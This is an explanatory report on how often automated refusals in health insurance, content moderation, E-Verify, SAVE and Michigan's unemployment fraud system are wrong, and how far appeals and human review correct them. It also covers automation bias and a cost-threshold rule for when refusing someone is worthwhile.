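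Better letters don't help everyone equally. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied 30,000 elderly people who probably qualified for food assistance but didn't receive it. Over nine months, 6 percent of those who were not contacted enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those who got a letter saying they were likely eligible and 18 percent of those who got the letter and an offer of help with the application. But the people who responded had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled without prompting. Better appeal notices seem likely to raise the number of appeals while still missing some of the people in the worst position, though the percentages may not carry over.

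Meta publishes one figure by language, the share of automatically removed Facebook content that it later restored. This was 24.7 percent for Maltese, 23.1 percent for Italian, 10.7 percent for English and 5.9 percent for Slovenian. Meta presents the figure as a rough indicator of accuracy, but it depends on how often people complain as well as on how often the software is wrong. The Italian rate is about four times the Slovenian one, which may mean that the software makes more mistakes in Italian or that Italian speakers are more inclined to object. Publishing the number of complaints in each language would help separate these explanations.

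### Are most of the unappealed refusals right?

A low appeal rate could mean that most people accept their refusals because they were correct, or that appealing is too hard. Checking a random sample of all refusals, including those nobody appealed, would test these explanations, because more of the undisputed refusals should turn out to be wrong if appealing is too hard.

The health department's inspector general had medical and coding experts review a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The resulting 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care*, found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some of those cases the insurer had said that documents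 were missing when the file already contained enough to approve the request, so missing paperwork is sometimes the wrong explanation when a refusal is later reversed.

In 2019 patients and doctors appealed 7.5 percent of refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80 percent of those, or roughly 6 percent of all refusals. If 13 percent of all refusals were wrong, most were probably right despite the high reversal rate, but appeals corrected at most about half of the mistakes. They probably corrected fewer, since some reversals came from new documents and not from errors.

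The inspector general also sampled refused payments and found that 18 percent should have gone through. Most of these errors came from staff overlooking something, such as a document, or from software that the insurer hadn't programmed or updated correctly. Few other sources trace wrong refusals to human or software errors.

Between 2019 and 2024, the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage rose from 7.5 to 11.5 percent, but KFF found that insurers still reversed more than eight in ten appealed refusals every year. If the people who appeal are the ones with the strongest cases, the overturn rate should have fallen as more people joined them. The additional appellants must have won about as often as the earlier ones, so many of the refusals that people previously didn't appeal were winnable. This isn't a controlled test, because insurers may also have changed what they refuse.

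For marketplace claims, a harmless explanation for the low appeal rate is more plausible. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, for 25 percent of refusals, and medical necessity for only 5 percent. Another 36 percent were listed as "other." Nobody needs to appeal the refusal of a duplicate claim, or of a claim that a clinic has since refiled and been paid for, though KFF notes that the original claim still counts as refused. The 0.3 percent appeal rate is therefore weaker evidence that appealing is difficult than it appears to be. The survey results still suggest that some customers with a good case didn't know they could take it further.

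Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct worldwide, which the company summarized as about one wrong removal in ten. Meta was measuring its own decisions, but the figures include removals that nobody appealed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said that the rate of mistakes held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals.

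If the one-in-ten figure holds in the EU, about 2.4 million of the 23.8 million removals were mistakes. Meta restored 786,034 items after complaints, so complaints may have fixed about a third of them. This estimate depends heavily on the error rate. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Meta reported that its automated systems on Facebook in the EU were right 96 percent of the time in the second half of 2025. At that rate, only about 950,000 removals would have been wrong, and complaints would have fixed most of them.

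The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta doesn't give users a way to challenge moderation decisions that meets the requirements of the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

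## Does human review catch the errors?

An appeal only helps the people who file one, but a gatekeeper can also have an employee check doubtful cases before refusing anyone. The best evidence that this can work comes from E-Verify, where staff review a case when a worker's details don't match immigration records. Westat estimated that in fiscal year 2009, about 90 percent of the final nonconfirmations in cases that reached USCIS went to unauthorized workers, and that the share would have been about 58 percent without the staff review.

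Without the review, 58 percent of E-Verify's final nonconfirmations would have been correct, or about 73 wrong ones for every 100 correct ones. With the review, 90 percent were correct, or about 11 wrong ones per 100 correct, so it prevented roughly six in seven of the wrong ones.

### What E-Verify's reviewers look up

The reviewers are USCIS employees called Management Program Assistants. They search databases that the automatic check covers only partly or not at all, such as applications to extend or change a visa, asylum applications, the register of foreign students, and immigration court files. One tool let them search up to 12 databases with a single login, but it was so slow that some reviewers checked the databases one by one while they waited for it.

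How much the review helped depended on why the case had failed:

| Why the case needed review | FNC accuracy without review | FNC accuracy with review | Wrong FNCs per 100 correct ones, without and with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying number missing or mismatched | 76% | 95% | 31, then 5 |
| Name or date of birth did not match | 72% | 92% | 38, then 9 |
| Record found, but not the right to work | 31% | 75% | 228, then 33 |
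| Employer reported a different name or photo | 14% | 79% | 630, then 27 |
| All USCIS cases | 58% | 90% | 73, then 11 |

The "without review" figures come from a model, since USCIS never switched the review off. Like all Westat's accuracy rates, they are weakened by the assumption that 64.5 percent of authorized workers clear a mismatch.

The case counts are more reliable. In fiscal year 2009, E-Verify checked 383,000 noncitizens whose Social Security records showed permanent permission to work. The software cleared 337,000 of them, and the reviewers cleared another 25,000, who never had to contest a mismatch. Only 2,000 cleared a mismatch by contesting it, about one for every 12 the reviewers cleared. If those 25,000 had received mismatches and 64.5 percent had cleared them, almost 9,000 authorized workers would have ended up with a final nonconfirmation.

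The reviewers achieved this with very little discretion. Their manual spells out how to decide each case, and a reviewer who thinks common sense should settle one has to pass it to a supervisor. When Westat studied them, their rules for matching names were stricter than the software's. A reviewer could spend time searching databases for an exact match that the software wouldn't have required, and some authorized workers got mismatches as a result. Reviewers also didn't use what the automatic search had already found, and they couldn't see which documents the worker had shown. Westat recommended looser rules and more discretion for experienced staff.

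Once a USCIS case had become a final nonconfirmation, reviewers also couldn't change the result in the system, even if they later learned that the worker was authorized.

Staff do not review name mismatches in Social Security's records before they go out. In 2009, 76 percent of the final nonconfirmations that began this way were correct, against 95 percent for name mismatches in DHS's records, which staff do review. Some of that gap must exist because DHS checks mostly noncitizens, who are more likely to be unauthorized. It is still odd that the check responsible for a third of all wrong final answers was the one staff did not review.

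### The accuracy of manual SAVE checks

USCIS employees do similar lookups for SAVE when the computer can't confirm someone's citizenship or immigration status. GAO's *Immigration Status Verification for Benefits* (2017) reported that USCIS put the accuracy of these manual checks at 99 percent. The rate was still 99 percent in 2024 but fell to 98 percent in 2025, and USCIS cut its target from 99 to 97 percent, according to The Washington Times (2026). The agency told Congress that cases had become more complex and that it had lost many experienced employees in the government's 2025 buyouts, but it didn't explain the lower target.

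A drop from 99 to 98 percent roughly doubles the error rate. But 98 percent is still a good score, and what it doesn't measure is a bigger problem than the drop.

The accuracy rate leaves out everyone who never gets a manual check. GAO found that from fiscal year 2012 to 2016, most of the agencies that SAVE prompted to request a manual check didn't complete the required steps. USCIS monitored 40 agencies for this failure, and only four improved. If a benefits office stopped at the computer's first answer and turned away an eligible applicant, the error didn't count against the accuracy rate, because no reviewer had made it.

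The rate also covers all manual checks, while a state election office sees only the people whom reviewers couldn't confirm as citizens. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 voters, 930 of whom are citizens, and wrongly report 20 citizens as noncitizens. The reviewers are right 98 percent of the time, but 22 percent of the 90 people reported to the state are citizens, the same share that the Bipartisan Policy Center found among voters SAVE had flagged. These numbers are invented, but they show that both published figures can be true at once.

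The 98 percent rate applies to manual checks, not to all 60 million voter searches, so the Washington Times was wrong to infer from it and the large number of searches that thousands of citizens are being flagged. The conclusion may still be right, because DHS had flagged more than 25,000 voters by March 2026, and 22 percent of that is about 5,500.

The most common mistakes involve people born abroad who were citizens from birth or became citizens as children. Many of them have no official record of their citizenship. A careful reviewer can search every federal database and find nothing, or only an old green card record. Any proof is in the voter's own papers, which the reviewer doesn't ask for at this stage.

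Claims about SAVE's mistakes also need checking. Travis County told DHS that the Texas Department of Public Safety had already verified the citizenship of 65 of the county's 97 flagged voters. The department later found proof of citizenship for 11. The 65 were probably all the flagged voters who had registered to vote through the department.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency accidentally created a comparison between fraud decisions made by a computer alone and those involving a human. In October 2013, the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud. Until August 2015, MiDAS decided many cases by itself and referred others to an investigator.

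The agency, not the state auditor, later rechecked all 62,784 fraud findings from that period that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| | Computer decided alone | Computer referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share the agency reversed | 85% | 44% |
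| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The findings that an investigator had handled were much more accurate, but a second review still rejected nearly half of them. The table doesn't show how many errors the investigators caught, because it includes only people who received a fraud penalty and leaves out anyone an investigator cleared. MiDAS may also have sent investigators the stronger cases, in which case some of the difference isn't due to human judgment.

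The investigators probably did so badly partly because the agency's method was at fault. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained 6,872 reversals it had made by May 2017. In 72 percent of them, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a roofer earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, was laid off, and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging turns this into $500 in every week, so the roofer appears to have hidden wages while claiming benefits. An investigator who works from the same quarterly total will reach the same wrong answer. Only a weekly breakdown from the employer would help, and the agency said employers were often slow to provide one.

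A reversal doesn't always mean the person had done nothing wrong. If the employer never sent a weekly breakdown, the agency reversed the finding by default, which may have cleared some people who did commit fraud. The agency also said that most of the people it cleared had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but without intending fraud. Comparing two sets of wage figures can't reveal intent, but an investigator could at least have asked about it.

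The complete recheck of MiDAS cases found an error rate of 85 percent for the computer's own decisions and about 70 percent overall. The often-quoted 93 percent is too high for the whole period. It comes from an earlier state review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). University of Michigan (2024) later gave it as the system's error rate.

That 70 percent also bears on whether people who don't appeal have usually been refused correctly. Only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, or about 7 percent, were resolved through appeals. The inspector general's sample suggested that most refusals in Medicare Advantage were right, but most of the Michigan findings that nobody appealed were wrong. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives one reason people didn't appeal. The state auditor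 found that the agency hadn't properly notified the people it accused in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time.

Since August 2015, only trained staff have been allowed to make fraud findings. That solved one problem, but the pandemic then exposed a backlog of investigations. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, auditors found that in December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 fraud investigations open and had neither refused nor paid the claims connected to nearly 80 percent of them.

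### Insurers that sign refusals in batches

Many states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had doctors sign refusals without doing most of that review, according to internal documents and former employees cited by ProPublica.

Cigna keeps a list, called PxDx, of the tests and procedures it accepts for each diagnosis. When a claim doesn't fit the list, the computer marks it for refusal and a company doctor signs off on the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off on 50.

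Former executives told ProPublica that a properly reviewed refusal can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many cheap claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated that this would turn down 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refused claim, so the policy would have lost money if a doctor had opened each file. The legal requirement for review had protected patients with small bills because it made refusals expensive, until batch signing made complying almost free.

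Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that about 80 percent of the refusals Cigna's customers appealed were overturned. If both figures hold, appeals corrected about 4 percent of all PxDx refusals.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the few who persisted. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had shown he lacked vitamin D. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read similar records and decided that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. One case can't prove that insurers' own doctors review appeals badly, but a lack of time or information probably doesn't explain this decision.

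Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It said that PxDx exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews happen after treatment and so don't deny anyone care, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In court, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm." That denial has some merit, since PxDx is closer to a lookup table than to the AI systems it is often grouped with, but a patient with an unusual diagnosis gets the same refusal from either.

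Customers sued Cigna in California in 2023. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge let part of the case go ahead in 2025 but dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs whose refusals, according to Cigna, hadn't gone through PxDx. Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, the two sides asked for a schedule running from October 2026 to March 2027 for arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

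The other major case concerns nH Predict, a program that UnitedHealth's naviHealth uses for patients in skilled nursing facilities. The plaintiffs say it replaced doctors' judgment in decisions to stop paying for care. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. The remaining part of the lawsuit is based on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims.

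In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether it had designed the nH Predict program to supplant doctors. UnitedHealth must also produce records on the pay, performance evaluations and discipline of the staff who recommend whether care should continue. It does not have to produce the program's source code or rules. The personnel records may be the more useful evidence, because it hardly matters that a human made the final decision if employees were marked down for disagreeing with the program.

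In August, the parties were still fighting over UnitedHealth's request to amend its defense (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Neither court has ruled on how much a doctor must do for a refusal to count as reviewed.

### Experiments on people who check a computer's advice

Psychologists call the habit of accepting a computer's advice without checking it "automation bias." *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes the two kinds of mistake it produces, which are following wrong advice and missing problems the computer didn't flag. For someone reviewing eligibility decisions, the first usually means confirming a false rejection and the second means missing a false acceptance.

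Wrong advice from software does lead people to make more errors, but the measured effect is moderate. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of software that advises doctors. Where the results could be pooled, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes research on pilots, doctors and soldiers, which suggests that people skip their own checks most when they have a lot to attend to. A reviewer with a queue of several thousand refusals is in that position.

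*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 people, repeated that result. It also found "selective adherence," meaning that participants accepted advice more readily when it fit a stereotype, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

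The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert. That is plausible, but officials may also respond differently from the general public.

People may trust advice in general, whether it comes from a computer or an expert. An agency that tries to fix automation bias by telling reviewers to be skeptical of the machine may therefore miss part of the problem, because reviewers could be just as quick to agree with a colleague.

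In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. He also argued that the requirement lets agencies adopt bad algorithms and then blame the person who signed off on the decision. He wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

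E-Verify's staff review is a good counterexample to the broad version of this claim, and it would also pass Green's test. Its reviewers look for a missing record, which usually settles the question. Green's evidence comes largely from people judging predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where nothing in the file can prove the prediction wrong. People seem to be decent at catching record errors when they have the records, but poor at catching inference errors.

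### Reviewers who work with language models

A hiring experiment shows how closely people can follow an AI system's advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst, with simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). When the AI was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates about 90 percent of the time (HCAMag, *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*).

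This result isn't directly comparable to the Dutch one, though it sounds much worse. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with advice from a person, while Wilson and colleagues compared biased advice with none. The candidates in the hiring study were also equally good, so no single choice was a mistake that a careful reviewer could have caught, and the bias appeared only in the totals. In a survey that HCAMag cites, 80 percent of organizations with AI hiring tools said that they don't reject anyone without human review, but a manager who checks rejected applicants one at a time will never see this kind of bias.

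Language models also explain themselves fluently, which makes their advice more believable. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can make people rely on an AI system too much, unless checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. Asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces the problem. An office that reviews refusals could easily try this, though it would take longer than signing off refusals in batches.

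Human review is also difficult when the AI system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, right, and concludes that giving them meaningful help is "non-trivial." A reviewer who always agrees with a system that is wrong once in 50 cases will be right 98 percent of the time but catch none of its errors.

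An operator could also use a language model to decide appeals. Fatigue would not affect it, and it could read every file, which Cigna's doctors did not do. There is little direct evidence on how well this works for refused benefits or closed accounts. The nearest comparison is academic peer review, where someone also has to accept or reject a written case.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compares human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, with reviews written entirely by language models. The models' ratings were closer together than people's. They differed most from human ratings on weak papers, where models would have accepted work that people rejected. Reviewers who used a language model but gave the final rating themselves still distinguished good papers from bad ones to some degree, but less sharply than reviewers working without one. An appeals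 model that was lenient in the same way would reverse many refusals, including a lot of correct ones, and people could easily mistake its high overturn rate for fairness.

A model can also defer to another machine. *Trusting the Tool* tests language models that look for security flaws in software using a conventional code scanner, and describes their deference to the scanner as "asymmetric." It tries remedies from research on people, such as making the model commit to an answer before it sees the scanner's. An appeals model that receives the original refusal along with the file could defer to that refusal in the same way. If it is a version of the model that made the refusal, it probably also makes many of the same mistakes.

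### What makes a review more than a signature

Whether reviewers catch errors seems to depend most on whether they have evidence that the software didn't use. E-Verify's reviewers had little discretion, clumsy tools and no special training as immigration officers, but they still prevented most of the wrong final answers because they could see files that the software hadn't searched. Michigan's investigators had far more discretion, but many of their findings rested on the same averaged wages as the computer's. The Texas counties that cleared flagged voters used driver's license records that SAVE hadn't used.

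Reviewers need enough time, since nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, but time alone doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors. Another hour with the roofer's quarterly wage total wouldn't have helped a reviewer see that the rejection was wrong.

Cigna's doctors presumably had the authority to approve any claim in the batch, but they had no reason to open it. E-Verify's reviewers, by contrast, faced formal limits on their authority. Only a supervisor could clear the common-sense cases, and no reviewer could undo a final nonconfirmation.

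The case for independent review is weaker than it looks, because no one has run a trial in which inside and outside reviewers judge the same refusals. The evidence for it is that Van Terheyden won only when his file went to a reviewer outside the company, and that automatic outside review may be why Medicare Advantage insurers reverse so many of their own refusals.

Feedback on outcomes is the condition these systems most often lacked. E-Verify's reviewers could leave comments about a wrong record, but nobody routinely reviewed those comments, according to Westat. Michigan did get feedback from appeals. The state auditor found that judges had upheld the fraud finding in only 8 percent of them, Open Minds reported. These rulings were evidence that something was wrong with the agency's method, but MiDAS went on deciding fraud cases by itself for almost two years.

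## What does correcting an error cost, and who pays?

Most workers who cleared an E-Verify mismatch in the late 2000s spent $50 or less doing it, but a few lost hundreds or thousands of dollars, according to interviews in Westat's 2009 evaluation. There seem to be no newer figures. Prices have risen by about half since then, so dollar amounts from that period are not current estimates.

Of the 115 workers who talked about costs, 47 had spent nothing, 28 had spent up to $50, 25 had spent more, and 15 couldn't give a clear total. The smallest cost was $1, which one worker paid to park at a Social Security office. The largest was $6,700, the total for a man who went nearly seven months without working and also had legal bills for getting his papers corrected.

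The average is much higher than the typical cost. Westat published the amounts only in ranges, which imply an average of about $110 to $210 for the 100 workers who gave a figure. One man's loss of $6,700 accounts for at least 30 percent of the total.

Lost wages were the main expense for many people, and 45 workers mentioned transport costs, usually $10 or less. Of the 99 workers who discussed time off, about half had lost no work time, 34 had lost a day or less, and 14 had lost more than a day, including four who had lost more than a week.

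The interviews probably understate the cost. Westat visited only employers with at least four mismatches in three months, which left out most small firms, and a worker who was never hired because of a mismatch may not know that was the reason. Some workers, though, may have included the cost of renewing a work permit, which they would have had to pay anyway.

Employers who broke the rules caused some of the worst losses. Of 161 workers who described how their employer reacted, 59 reported harm. Employers kept 36 of them from working while they contested the mismatch, refused to hire 14, delayed training for 8, dismissed 4 and did not pay 3 for work they had already done.

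Preventing another mismatch could take longer than clearing the current one. To find out which DHS record was wrong, a worker had to request their records under the Privacy Act, sometimes from several parts of the department. GAO found that DHS took an average of 104 days to answer such requests in fiscal year 2009, while the worker had eight working days to contact the agency about the mismatch.

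### What employers and agencies spend

| Who pays | For what | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Clearing a mismatch | $50 or less for three in four | 2009 report |
| Employer | A year of using E-Verify | Nothing for 77%, a median of $400 for those with costs | 2008 |
| Employer | Entering one case | About 7 minutes | 2026 |
| USCIS | Staff review before a mismatch | $7 | 2008 |
| USCIS | Resolving a contested mismatch | $34 | 2008 |
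| SSA | Resolving a contested mismatch | $48 | 2009 report |

About 95 percent of employers told Westat that the indirect costs of E-Verify, such as reassigning staff or delaying production, were a slight burden or none. Running costs were higher for heavy users, averaging $14,700 a year among employers that had such costs and submitted at least 1,000 cases in three months.

None of these figures shows what it costs an employer to handle a mismatch, which means finding the worker, explaining the notice in private, and keeping the job open. The current official estimate, in a May 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), doesn't give a separate time for mismatches either. USCIS estimated 0.121 hours per query and 2,045,781 hours a year for the whole program. It put the public's total cost at $1,887,000, which is less than a dollar an hour and so evidently leaves out wages.

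The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA 2026) objected to the official total. It multiplied the published numbers of respondents by the published times and got about 503,855 hours, a quarter of that total. The official total is probably higher because most employers enter more than one case a year, and USCIS didn't publish the number of cases it assumed. But the official total also looks too low by another calculation. At 0.121 hours each, the 43.5 million workers whom employers checked in fiscal year 2024 would take about 5.3 million hours. Software that copies details from an electronic Form I-9 may explain some of the gap, but nobody outside the agency can check.

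The agencies' cost estimates are also old. In December 2009, USCIS expected to spend $508 million on a voluntary E-Verify through fiscal year 2020, and SSA expected to spend almost $66 million from 2010 to 2015. GAO judged USCIS's estimate only "minimally credible," partly because nobody had tested how the figure would change with the number of cases. SSA told Westat that a national mandate would require 1,500 more field staff.

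Correcting errors was a small part of that spending. SSA processed 88,235 mismatch cases in fiscal year 2009, which would have cost about $4.2 million at $48 each.

Preventing a mismatch was cheaper still. In spring 2008, USCIS staff reviewed cases before mismatches went out and cleared 55 percent of the cases. Reviewing 100 cases cost $700. Without the review, 55 authorized workers would have received mismatches. If 64.5 percent of them had cleared these at $34 each, USCIS would have spent about $1,200. The automatic search of naturalization records, added that May, saved SSA about $160,000 in its first eight weeks by preventing about 3,300 contested mismatches.

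These savings include only the government's money. An authorized worker who contests a mismatch at a Social Security office costs SSA $48, while one who gives up costs it nothing. USCIS reimburses SSA, so on paper USCIS's budget improves when fewer people contest. There is no evidence that USCIS has discouraged contests for this reason, and its searches and emails have had the opposite effect. But an estimate that leaves out workers' losses will understate the cost of weak notices.

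### What an employer risks by keeping or losing a worker

An employer that knowingly keeps an unauthorized worker can be fined, and one that keeps a worker after a final nonconfirmation must report this to DHS. If the employer instead dismisses an authorized worker after a final nonconfirmation, the law protects it from liability. Its only cost is finding a replacement, which may be small in a job with high turnover.

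Federal discrimination law narrows this gap a little. It forbids employers to fire or refuse to hire workers because of their national origin or, for most authorized workers, their citizenship status. A judge can order reinstatement and back pay. But an employer that carelessly fails to pass on mismatch notices to any of its workers may not have discriminated. GAO wrote in 2010 that workers who lose their jobs because employers ignore E-Verify's rules "receive no protection or remedies under federal law." Officials at the Justice Department office that handles discrimination complaints told GAO there was no way to compensate people dismissed over a wrong final nonconfirmation.

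There was little enforcement. USCIS and that office signed an agreement in March 2010 to share cases, but USCIS still referred none in the months that followed. E-Verify's records can't show that an employer rejected someone for being foreign. Of the 2,320 employers in Westat's survey, 17.1 percent admitted restricting a worker's assignments until E-Verify confirmed the worker, 15.4 percent admitted delaying training, and 2.4 percent admitted cutting pay.

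In the survey, about 17 percent of employers also said E-Verify had made them more willing to hire foreign-born workers, and only 2 percent said it had made them less willing. This is some evidence that E-Verify doesn't make employers avoid immigrants. Employers may be more comfortable hiring when they don't have to judge documents themselves. However, employers were describing their own behavior, and Westat found that they underreported other violations.

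In those years, employers also faced little risk of being penalized for keeping unauthorized workers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that investigates employers, issued only 52 fines after audits of Form I-9 in fiscal year 2009. About 8 percent of employers whose workers had received negative final answers told Westat they had never dismissed any of those workers. Some employers had a financial reason to avoid E-Verify. For example, a few temporary staffing agencies said they had lost clients who wanted unauthorized workers.

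USCIS's *Supporting Statement* of 2016 acknowledged that misuse of E-Verify could cause citizens and authorized workers to lose their jobs. In an earlier version, USCIS had asked for comments on a better way to review final nonconfirmations, but it dropped this from the 2016 document and said it would study the matter further. There was still no formal appeal in 2025.

### Stricter enforcement in 2026

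The risk of being too lenient has grown for employers. The 1,579 federal contractors that the government notified in November 2026 hold more than $53 billion in contracts, an average of about $34 million each. Contractors that don't comply could face cancelled contracts or a ban on future ones, according to Newsroom America's *DHS and GSA Flag $53 Billion in Federal Contracts Potentially Noncompliant* (2026). (GSA is the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing.)

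The government found these firms by matching E-Verify records against contracting data. *E-Verify Enforcement*, a November 2026 alert by the law firm Wiley, lists the possible violations in the sample notice:

- The firm didn't enroll, or didn't register as a federal contractor.
- Its identification numbers were missing, or its details didn't match the government's contractor register.
- It didn't create cases for workers on a federal contract.

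Some of these firms, like a worker with a mismatch, may have done nothing worse than enter a number wrongly. They have 30 calendar days to reply and can argue in writing that the government's records are wrong. If they don't reply, the contracting officer may review the case, but the contract doesn't end automatically. These terms are better than a worker gets. None of the listed violations involves failing to give a worker a notice or dismissing someone too early, so a contractor could comply fully with the letter and still mishandle every mismatch.

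Employers are also disputing how ICE treats paperwork mistakes. The 1996 law that created the E-Verify pilot also gave employers acting in good faith 10 days to correct technical mistakes on Form I-9. In March 2026, ICE reclassified 11 kinds of mistake from technical to substantive, so employers can be fined for them without a chance to correct them. In *Request for Reconsideration of March 2026 Form I-9 Enforcement Policy Changes*, a letter on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Shen (2026) objects that ICE made the change through an online fact sheet, without advance notice or public comment, and that auditors have applied it from different dates.

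The Chamber represents employers, who have an interest in avoiding fines, and ICE could reasonably answer that an incomplete form may mean nobody did the check. But the Chamber's complaint is that a clerical error unrelated to anyone's right to work now carries a serious penalty, and that employers have lost the chance to correct it. Workers face a similar problem with E-Verify. The fines may also make employers warier of workers with complicated papers, though it is too early for evidence of that.

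### When is it worth refusing someone?

A simple rule can compare the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a person is ineligible, given everything the gatekeeper knows. Let R be the cost of a false rejection and A the cost of a false acceptance. Refusing the person has an expected cost of (1 − p)R, because it does harm only if the person is eligible. Admitting the person has an expected cost of pA. Refusing is the better choice when pA is greater than (1 − p)R, which is the same as

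p > R / (R + A).

If rejecting an eligible person is as harmful as approving an ineligible one, the gatekeeper should refuse anyone who is more likely than not to be ineligible. If a false rejection is nine times as harmful, the gatekeeper should refuse only when it is more than 90 percent sure that the person is ineligible.

The chance of correction affects R. Suppose a share s of wrongly refused people get the decision corrected, at a cost of k each, and the rest suffer a loss L. Then

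R = s × k + (1 − s) × L.

The following table uses invented costs. Correcting an error costs $200, an uncorrected error costs the person $10,000 in lost income, and a false acceptance costs $5,000.

| Chance of correction (s) | Cost of a false rejection (R) | Refuse only if the probability of ineligibility exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | $984 | 16% |
| 0.9 | $1,180 | 19% |
| 0.645 | $3,679 | 42% |
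| 0.5 | $5,100 | 50% |
| 0.1 | $9,020 | 64% |

If a wrongful refusal has a 90 percent chance of being corrected, the gatekeeper can refuse people on fairly weak evidence, because most mistakes cost only $200. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs to be about 50 percent sure that a refusal is right. An operator with a poor appeals process should therefore refuse fewer people, or improve its appeals before refusing more.

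Westat assumed that s is 0.645 for all authorized workers with a mismatch and 0.92 for those who are properly informed. Raising s from 0.645 to 0.92 would lower R by $2,695 for each wrongly flagged worker, or about $91 million for the roughly 33,700 authorized workers with mismatches in fiscal year 2009. If an uncorrected error cost only $1,000, the total saving would still be about $7.4 million, more than SSA spent on resolving mismatches that year.

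At these costs, most E-Verify refusals pass the test. About 84 percent of its first negative answers in fiscal year 2009 went to unauthorized workers, well above every threshold in the table. But when E-Verify couldn't find a visitor's I-94 number, only 6 percent of the resulting final nonconfirmations were correct. Refusing people on that evidence would have made sense only if nearly 99 percent of the wrong refusals were later corrected. Waiting two weeks for the border paperwork and running the check again would have been much better.

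The formula also shows why employers may be too quick to dismiss workers. Suppose replacing a worker costs an employer $1,000, and the employer estimates that keeping an unauthorized one would cost it $5,000. The employer then does better by dismissing a worker whenever the chance that the worker is unauthorized exceeds 17 percent. If only half of wrong refusals get corrected, counting the worker's losses raises that threshold to 50 percent. An employer who sees a 30 percent chance that a worker is unauthorized will therefore do better by dismissing the worker, even though dismissal causes more total harm than keeping them.

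The rule is simplified in several ways. People who contest a refusal and lose bear the cost of contesting as well as the loss from the refusal. The chance of correction may fall if a stricter system sends more people to the same few staff. Besides accepting or refusing, a gatekeeper can usually ask for more information before deciding.

### Why R and A are hard to put in dollars

A $200 cost is harder on a hotel cleaner who needs this week's pay than on a systems analyst. An average also hides large losses, like those of the worker who lost $6,700, and if the same people get mismatches at each new job, they pay each time.

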